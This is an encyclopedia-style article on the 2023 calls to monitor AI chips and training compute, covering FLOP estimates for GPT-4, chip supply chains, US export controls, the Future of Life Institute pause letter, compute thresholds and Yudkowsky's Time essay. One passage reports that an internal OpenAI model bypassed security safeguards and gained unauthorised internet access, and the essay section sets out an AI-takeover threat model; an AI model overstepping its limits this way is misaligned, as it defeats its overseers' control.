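# Calls to track GPUs and monitor AI computing power internationally after ChatGPT, 2023

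## Training compute, AI chips and what was monitored before March 2023

In 2023 some AI researchers, company leaders and officials called on governments to control advanced artificial intelligence by monitoring or limiting the computer chips used to train it. The calls began in March, after OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. An open letter asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems. An essay in *Time* magazine urged governments to track every graphics chip sold. OpenAI's leaders proposed an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke in favour of the idea. These people disagreed about how strict the control should be, but most of them wanted to apply it to the chips because of how developers build AI models.

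### How training works and how to measure it

A large AI model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are useless. Training software feeds the model text, much of it from the internet, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the better direction and moves on to the next batch of text. After thousands or millions of these updates, the model predicts well enough to write code or answer questions. The whole process is called a training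 run, and for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, it takes weeks or months.

Compute, short for computing power, here mostly means the total amount of calculation in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Writers often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed and has a nearly identical abbreviation.

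Where a developer publishes the size of its model and its dataset, anyone can estimate the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation behind a research group's public database of AI models, gives the rule of thumb. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to find the corrections costs about twice as much again, so the sum comes to 6:

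training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

Meta's Llama 3.1 model of 2024 has 405 billion parameters and went once through about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

OpenAI published neither figure for GPT-4. In such cases outsiders count the hardware instead:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Manufacturers publish the peak speed of their chips. The data sheet from NVIDIA (2021) for the A100, a leading data-centre chip of the time, lists 312 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. No large run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% of peak as typical. If a developer runs 25,000 A100s, their combined peak is 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and at 35% of peak they perform 2.73 × 10^18. Over 90 days, or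 7.776 million seconds, that comes to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 million billion billion arithmetic steps.

Epoch AI lists the same figure for GPT-4, though the inputs above are only an illustration. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, estimates nearly the same total, 2.15 × 10^25, from about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days, which implies that the chips achieved about 40–44% of their peak performance. Both estimates depend on second-hand reports. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain class of estimate, where the 90% interval extends to a factor of 31 in either direction. Only OpenAI knew the actual figure in 2023, so anyone else who wanted to base a rule on GPT-4's compute had to rely on estimates.

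By the same arithmetic, a single A100 running at 35% of its peak would need about 6,000 years for the run. It also has too little memory to hold the model. The larger version of the chip has 80 gigabytes, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, needs 350 gigabytes just to store its 175 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Developers therefore have to split both the model and the training text across clusters of thousands of linked chips.

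Few organisations could afford to train a frontier model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. It puts the cost of the training run at $40 million, which covers electricity and the value the chips lost during training. Most developers without $800 million rented chips instead, but only a few cloud companies had a large enough cluster. The cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

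Developers accepted the bills because more compute had reliably produced better models. Researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its size, data and compute grow, a pattern known as "scaling laws". These laws predict particular skills less reliably, and some skills appear suddenly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an overview by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, reports that the compute used for notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Most of the growth therefore came from buying more chips, and larger purchases are easier for a government to notice.

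Any fixed amount of training compute soon falls behind the frontier. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and its figure for xAI's Grok-3 was more than twenty times its estimate for GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month.

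### AI chips and gaming GPUs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations in parallel. Manufacturers first developed GPUs to draw computer game graphics, but around 2010–2012 researchers found that the same parallel arithmetic suited neural networks. Manufacturers now sell gaming GPUs for home computers and specialised versions for data centres, such as Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100. Data centres also use chips that were never meant for graphics, such as Google's TPU. "AI chip" here means any of these data-centre chips. Nvidia calls both its gaming cards and its data-centre chips GPUs, so a demand to track "all GPUs", taken literally, would cover a great many household computers.

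The distinction depends less on raw speed than on the links between chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares the H100, which can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, with the RTX 4090, a top gaming card of the same generation, which can exchange 64. Chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so those with slow links spend much of the run waiting. If several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and read different text, they have to combine their corrections at every update. Chips that share a single layer of the network also have to exchange partial results during the calculation.

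Data-centre chips also tend to use less energy for the same work, and Nvidia's licence terms often keep gaming cards out of data centres. Training on gaming cards is still possible. Shavit cites experiments in which researchers trained models over slow connections, though this was substantially slower and more expensive. Running a finished model needs far less traffic between chips, so people can do it on consumer GPUs. Control over AI chips could therefore govern the training of a frontier model much more effectively than its later use.

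### Why compute looked easier to govern

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so copies of a published training method remain even if the original is withdrawn. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Trained models are also hard to contain, since a thief needs to copy the file only once. People are hard to measure, and state monitoring of researchers would conflict with their freedom of thought and association.

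Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. While one company is using a chip, nobody else can, and whoever houses it can disconnect it. Chips' specifications are public, and anyone with access to them can count them. Large numbers of chips are also conspicuous. 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the overview cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had capacities above 100 megawatts in 2023.

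The chips also came from very few firms. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs but did not manufacture the chips itself. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced manufacturing in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depended on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands made. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental of computing power outside China. A government could therefore start tracking the chips through a handful of companies. Newcomers could not easily bypass these companies, because ASML's machines had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop.

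Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this has limits. A satellite image may show a data centre, but most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and an operator could hide one underground. An inspector who knows that a building contains AI chips still doesn't know what is running on them. Shavit points out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were also already in use by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

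Compute is also only a proxy for danger. A small model for a narrow military or biological purpose may need little of it, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount that a given capability requires. The argument establishes that compute was the easiest of the four inputs to observe, but not that it would be easy to control.

### Rules and proposals before March 2023

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on sales of AI chips to China. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives the aim as restricting China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military applications. The rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. The law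 firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists a total link speed of 600 gigabytes per second or more as one test, alongside further criteria, with a presumption that the government would refuse a licence. The A100's link runs at exactly 600. Gaming chips fell outside the rule. Nvidia soon designed around the threshold by offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with a link speed of 400.

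The export controls applied to chips at the border. They did not create a general register of who owned AI chips or a system for inspecting how owners used them. In the United States, only the companies knew the details of their frontier training runs. According to Sastry and colleagues, officials usually learned of a new model when the public did.

A few researchers had been asking for more than this. Tim Hwang's 2018 paper *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* was among the first to treat computing power as a way to influence how AI developed. The most concrete proposals were submissions to the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022), an inquiry into the computing capacity the country needed. In August 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, led a submission by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, two of whom worked at the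 AI company Anthropic. It recommended more computing power for universities and asked the government to consider monitoring how AI developers used compute, in tiers, with closer oversight of larger amounts. Another submission, by Heim and Anderljung for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, suggested tiers for access to public computing facilities.

The review's final report, published on 6 March 2023, gave the risks one short paragraph and made no practical recommendations about them. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called this a missed opportunity in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. They wanted companies to report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps later to apply for a licence. They also wanted cloud providers to check the identity of their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,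 who had written that governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale."

Shavit's paper, which describes how inspectors could check what AI chips had been used for, is also part of this earlier work. It appeared in March 2023, days before the open letter that asked for a pause, and the letter's readers soon had reason to look for such methods.

### The calls of 2023 in order

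The main calls, with the government actions that came among them, were these:

- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes the open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **29 March:** *Time* publishes an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants an indefinite worldwide halt, a ceiling on training compute and the tracking of all GPUs sold.
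- **16 May:** Altman proposes to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable AI models.
- **22 May:** Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever propose an international authority like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects.
- **12 June:** Guterres says he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.
- **18 July:** The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI, and Guterres welcomes calls for a new UN body.
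- **17 October:** The US government revises its chip export controls and drops the test of link speed.
- **26 October:** Guterres launches an advisory body on AI.
- **30 October:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires US companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report large computing clusters.
- **1–2 November:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union endorse a declaration on AI risks that contains no limit on compute.

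## The pause letter and the meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4"

The first of the 2023 calls was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It is dated 22 March but became public about a week later, after the embargoed text leaked on social media. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and several researchers at Google's DeepMind. More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, and the institute's page later showed 31,810 signatures.

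### What the letter asked for

The signatories wanted every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Work on existing systems could continue, and the institute stressed that its request concerned only the few companies able to train anything beyond GPT-4.

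The signatories also wanted policymakers to develop longer-lasting rules in the meantime. These would create new AI regulators, establish liability for harm caused by AI, and provide a way to track highly capable AI systems and "large pools of computational capability", a phrase that suggests clusters and data centres rather than single chips. The institute did not define "large" or state who should do the tracking.

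The signatories mentioned compute in one other place, where they quoted a recent OpenAI statement that the most advanced efforts might at some point need "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models. They wrote that this point had come. A limit on growth is milder than a pause because it still lets each training run exceed the last, though by a smaller margin, while the pause would have held all new models at or below GPT-4's level.

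### From "more powerful" to more compute

No single scale measures how powerful an AI model is. One model may write better code while another gives better medical answers, and developers learn how capable a model is only by training and testing it. A ban on training more powerful systems therefore needs a substitute measure that people can check before training starts. Within days of the pause letter, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023).

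The Future of Life Institute addressed the same objection on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It replied that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold." This turned a vague statement about capability into a compute threshold, though only as an example and without a number.

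The wording was still inconsistent. Elsewhere in the FAQ, the institute described its request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", and a model's size usually means its number of parameters. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a larger model trained on less text may use less compute. A rule about size would therefore sometimes cover different models than a rule about compute.

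The scheme became more concrete in April, in a brief for governments, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The second of its seven recommendations was to regulate organisations' access to computing power. Suppose a company wants to rent 25,000 A100 chips for three months, about enough for another GPT-4. Under the brief, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. **Risk assessment.** The company completes a comprehensive assessment before it gets access to the chips. It has to include a detailed plan for minimising risks to individuals, communities and society, and to consider what may go wrong when other businesses build on the model. The company also has to vet its own customers.
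2. **Monitoring at data centres.** The government monitors how data centres on its territory use their compute. The institute took this idea from Whittlestone and colleagues' submission to the British review.
3. **Alerts from the chips.** If someone starts a large training run without authorisation, the chips' firmware, the built-in software that operates them, alerts the regulator. For this the institute pointed to Shavit's proposal.
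4. **Customer checks.** Cloud providers and high-volume sellers of the hardware verify who their customers are.

The institute wanted the customer checks because of two gaps in the US export controls. Exporters needed a licence only for certain destinations, so the government learned little from the controls about clusters assembled inside the United States or in unrestricted countries. Chinese companies had also avoided the controls by renting chips from cloud providers.

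The measures support one another. A risk assessment depends on the company coming forward, and monitoring might catch a company that does not. If a developer tried to escape notice at any one site by spreading a training run over several data centres, the customer checks and firmware alerts would offer further chances to detect it. But the firmware was a proposal in a research paper, and nobody had shown that the whole arrangement would work.

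The brief also gave no figure in FLOP for a "large" training run. The institute wanted each country to set up an AI agency, following a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek, and let it choose the threshold, which could be based on compute or on the number of people a system affected. This postponed the decision but would let officials revise the number later.

### GPT-4's compute as a dividing line

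OpenAI never disclosed how much compute it had used for GPT-4, so the institute relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI. According to the brief, GPT-4 had taken about 700% more compute (eight times as much) than the next closest model, Google's Minerva, and 7,000% more (71 times as much) than GPT-3. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI now estimates, these ratios put Minerva at about 2.6 × 10^24 and GPT-3 at about 3 × 10^23.

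The eightfold gap made a threshold more plausible. No other publicly known model came near GPT-4, so regulators could have set the threshold almost anywhere between Minerva and GPT-4 to separate the two. But the pause concerned models that labs had not yet trained, and a lab planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could not be sure whether the resulting model would exceed GPT-4.

The widest margin that Epoch AI allows is a factor of 31 in either direction, which would put GPT-4's training compute between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bottom of that range is little more than twice GPT-3's compute, and the top is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for any model up to mid-2025, including Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26.

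The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, since SemiAnalysis arrived at nearly the same total as Epoch AI. Inflection AI, a competitor of OpenAI, also reported that it had trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 10^25 FLOP, as its weaker predecessor had. That would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more, which is consistent with both estimates. But Inflection presumably had no access to OpenAI's records either, so its figure may rest on the same rumours as the other estimates.

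The pause was supposed to be verifiable, but to check whether a lab had kept to it, an outsider would have needed to know the compute used for GPT-4 and for the lab's current training runs. The companies published neither figure. OpenAI could have released the first, but the second required the monitoring that the institute was only beginning to propose.

The institute was right that compute is a useful proxy for power, but two models with the same compute can differ considerably. Epoch AI has tested the relationship on models whose training compute is known. Its researchers fitted curves relating compute to scores on standard tests, left out one model at a time, and estimated that model's compute from its scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24, so it scored like a model with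 almost five times its compute.

### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding better training methods, data and model designs, so they need less compute each year to reach the same capability. This is known as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a fixed capability halves about every eight months, which makes it fall about eightfold in two years. With a rounder figure of tenfold every two years, and *t* in years, the formula is:

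compute needed after *t* years = compute needed at the start × 10^(−*t*/2)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold every two years, it falls by a factor of about 75 (10^(3.75/2)) over the roughly 3.75 years from March 2023 to December 2026. A threshold meant to cover every model as capable as the original GPT-4 would therefore have to drop from 2.1 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for GPT-3, a far weaker model from 2020.

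The result depends heavily on the rate. The table compares the round figure with Ho and colleagues' estimate, a slower rate and a faster one. The last column assumes A100 chips running at 35% of their peak speed. GPT-4's training run would have needed about 25,000 of them.

| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Reduction by December 2026 | New line for GPT-4's capability | A100s for a 90-day run |
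|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 13-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | about 1,900 |
| Halves every eight months | 49-fold | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP | about 510 |
| Falls tenfold every two years | 75-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | about 330 |
| Halves every six months | 180-fold | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | about 140 |

A government can find 25,000 A100s in one place fairly easily. A few hundred are much harder to find, and many companies and universities could have legitimate reasons to own that many. The lower threshold would also cover many models. In May 2025, the Epoch AI report *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

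The falling compute requirement would have mattered little during a six-month pause. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold every two years, it falls by a factor of only 1.8 in six months, which is small compared with the uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute. The decline is a problem for lasting rules because it makes their thresholds outdated. Examples are the 10^26 operations that the US government adopted in October 2023 and the 10^25 FLOP that the European Union adopted later.

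A lasting compute threshold would have to fall over time if GPT-4's capabilities are dangerous in themselves. Yudkowsky asked for a falling ceiling in his *Time* essay a week after the letter's date. If the purpose is to examine only the newest models, whose abilities nobody knows yet, the threshold would have to rise. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest training runs has grown 4.6-fold a year, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models well behind the frontier. The letter gives some support to both readings. The signatories named a fixed model as the limit but also worried about a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models".

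The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries, 25 of them with a numerical estimate. Fourteen of those estimates are higher than GPT-4's, including ones for models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Zhipu. The other eight models, among them OpenAI's o1 and o3, have no estimate. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have passed that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one), and it expected more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number above 10^25 FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

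By Lee's figures, Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete about 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the time OpenAI needed for one, so the biggest developers can now use such runs for experiments. Under a threshold set in March 2023, regulators would now have to deal with these experiments as well as finished products.

Deciding what to count has also become harder since 2024. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then train it further on selected examples, people's ratings or problems with checkable answers (post-training). Developers of reasoning models such as o1 use post-training to teach the model to work through a problem at length before it answers. These models also use more compute to answer each question, which is not included in their training totals. Epoch AI therefore does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their test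 scores.

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. A threshold between the two would have covered the older model and missed the newer flagship. This comparison counts only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI also expects the next flagship model to use more than GPT-4.5 did. GPT-5 may therefore have been a temporary exception to the trend of rising training compute, but a regulator would still have to decide whether post-training and experiments count towards the total.

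### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose work the letter cited. Its first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The four responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and result from the acts of the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. A longer extract in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023) shows that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought these were overshadowed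 by "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined future minds.

The institute replied in its FAQ that it did care about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, and named laws and standards against such harms that it had supported. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. These replies answer the charge of indifference, but they don't make a compute threshold any more useful against the harms the four authors had in mind. A biased hiring program may need very little training compute, and a pause on models beyond GPT-4 would have left every existing system in use.

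Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cited, had argued that present-day AI could already affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those risks worse. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, another cited researcher, defended the letter, saying it was sensible to prepare for events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. The two disagree mainly about whether the danger begins with systems more powerful than GPT-4.

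Other critics doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted in Fortune (2023), saw no realistic way to carry out the moratorium without government enforcement, and thought such enforcement would be "awful innovation policy". The signatories had named governments as the fallback, so they and Ng differed mainly over whether that was desirable. The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for this. That answer is reasonable for a six-month pause but does not support a longer one, and the institute conceded in its FAQ that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months."

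In *What's in a Pause?*, David Manheim (2023) wanted strict controls but rejected the pause. He wrote in September, as the six months ran out, that there were no clear criteria, no agreement among the companies and governments that mattered, and no reasonable way to monitor or enforce a pause. He argued that a company or country that stopped alone would benefit its least responsible rivals, and that even if all the companies promised to stop, they might carry on as before and only delay their releases a little.

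Manheim's alternative was to build the controls first. Countries would require developers to register models larger than GPT-3, along with their training data, intended uses and expected capabilities. They would also immediately pass laws, effective in 2025, banning anyone from training or deploying a system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. He wanted a body that could change the rules, since technology would soon overtake any fixed policy. His plan deals with enforcement better than the letter did, but it still sets its threshold at the size of GPT-4, which was undisclosed.

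In the comments under the essay, a reader, Tom McGrath, objected that Manheim was mixing up different kinds of AI. Some of Manheim's examples of harm, such as a program that could design chemical weapons, were specialised models that a pause on frontier systems would not affect. Manheim answered that governments needed to track compute for both kinds. That may be true for large specialised models, but the smallest ones would fall below any threshold high enough to be practical.

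No major lab paused. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the letter as a call that Silicon Valley did not heed. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which turned to what lawmakers should do next.

### Later calls without a compute figure

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal used a different criterion. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Russell, who also signed, said that it was "not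 a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The Statement defines what it would prohibit by capability and mentions no amount of compute. Its introduction defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition remains usable as algorithms improve, and applying it does not require knowing how much compute went into an earlier model. But a developer cannot measure a model's capability before the model exists, so an inspector would still need some earlier warning sign, and training compute is one of the few available. The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets a lower bar by saying "most cognitive tasks" instead of "essentially all".

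By 2026, the leaders of the companies that had ignored the pause were asking for ways to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wrote that the world lacked such tools, as Manheim had complained in 2023. The statement gives no compute figure. In September, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that Amodei and Altman had joined the calls for a slowdown.

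Each company then decided on its own to delay training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits, revised over time, on how intelligent AI systems may become.

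Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic can judge for itself which of its models meet that description. A government imposing the same wait on every company would have to define "advances the frontier", and would face the difficulty Mitchell had raised about "more powerful than GPT-4".

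## The call to track every GPU and enforce a moratorium by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter. He wrote in *Time* on 29 March 2023 that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted governments to stop large training runs everywhere, with no end date, and to be willing to bomb a data centre if a country refused. Yudkowsky had worked on advanced AI since 2001, according to Business Insider. Altman had tweeted earlier in 2023 that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI", DatacenterDynamics reported.

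### How the parts fit together

The policy takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay. It has six main parts, and each covers a gap that the others leave:

| Part | Purpose | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down large GPU clusters and large training runs | Ends the work that could produce a superhuman AI | Developers keep the means to break the rules at short notice |
| Cap training compute and lower the cap over the years | Draws the line between legal and illegal runs, and allows for better algorithms | A legal run eventually produces the AI that the ban should have prevented |
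| Exempt no government or military | Shows rivals that nobody is seeking an advantage | Military projects continue, and other countries refuse to stop |
| Make immediate multinational agreements | Keep developers from moving abroad | Training moves to the country with the weakest rules |
| Track all GPUs sold | Reveals who is assembling a cluster | Nobody can tell whether a country is obeying the cap |
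| Be ready to destroy a rogue data centre | Stops a country that ignores the agreements | A government that stays outside can carry on |

Yudkowsky gave a diplomatic reason for allowing no exemptions. If the policy began in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were trying to prevent a disaster, not get ahead. An American military programme would make that impossible to believe. He considered one exception, for AI systems trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but he would have dropped it at once if it complicated the ban.

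He did not say how many GPUs make a cluster "large", where the compute ceiling should start, how fast it should fall or who should keep the records of sales. Records of new sales would not cover chips that companies already owned.

The falling ceiling would make the other parts of the proposal harder to carry out each year. Once it had fallen to what a few hundred A100s can do in three months, air forces would have to find equipment that fits in one room. This may be why Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every GPU, not only large shipments. He also thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, so the system might have to work for decades while enforcement grew harder.

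### From extinction to air strikes

The case for using force has these steps:

1. If anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods and knowledge, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.
2. Nobody will know how to build one safely for a long time, and a fatal first attempt would leave nobody to learn from it.
3. Nobody can calculate in advance which training run will produce such an AI, so a lab might cross the critical line without noticing.
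4. One developer anywhere is enough, so the moratorium has to be worldwide.
5. Some government may refuse to take part, and milder pressure may not change its mind.
6. Extinction is worse than war, even nuclear war. Other countries should therefore be willing to destroy that government's cluster and accept some risk of nuclear retaliation.

Yudkowsky supported the first step by arguing that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people. An AI indifferent to people, he said, would still have uses for the matter they are made of. It would also think far faster than its opponents and would not stay confined to computers for long, since laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them. He accepted that people could in principle survive building such an AI, but only with precision, preparation and new scientific insights that nobody had. OpenAI planned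 to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, and Yudkowsky thought that just hearing this plan should make any sensible person panic.

A rough calculation shows which steps carry the weight. Let *p* be the probability that a particular cluster, if left alone, leads to extinction. Let *r* be the probability that destroying the cluster prevents this, and *q* the probability that the strike starts a nuclear war. If the war would kill half of humanity, the strike saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

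*q* < 2 × *p* × *r*

If *p* is 95% and *r* is 50%, the strike is worthwhile unless nuclear war is more than 95% likely. If *p* is 1%, that limit falls to 1%. A reader on the forum LessWrong made the same point under a copy of the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that most people would agree the proposals were "deranged" if the risk were about 1%, but that everyone would support them if it were 50% or more.

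The calculation depends on the risk from one cluster, which can be low even if superhuman AI is certain to be deadly. Someone may accept Yudkowsky's first step and still think the cluster is much too small to produce such an AI. He answers this in his third step, arguing that if nobody knows how large a cluster must be to be dangerous, every large cluster is suspect. The case also needs a fairly high *r*. A strike that leads a government to rebuild underground gains a few years at most, which helps only if someone uses the time. Counting future generations as well as living people would justify a much higher risk of war, and many people would take that as a reason to distrust the calculation.

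### The reception and Yudkowsky's clarifications

Some outlets emphasised the bombing. DatacenterDynamics, which covers the data-centre industry, opened with a sentence that mentioned the compute cap and GPU tracking but ended with the proposal to "blow up rogue data centers". Futurism wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used. Business Insider led with his demand to "shut it all down".

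At the White House on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. She pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a "comprehensive process" within the government. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction in the essay that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre repeated her answer about the process and thanked him for the drama.

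Neither of them mentioned GPUs, a limit on compute or air strikes, so the prediction had reached the White House within a day without the policy that went with it. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* also focused on extinction and the moratorium, and The Independent mentioned the laughter in its headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023).

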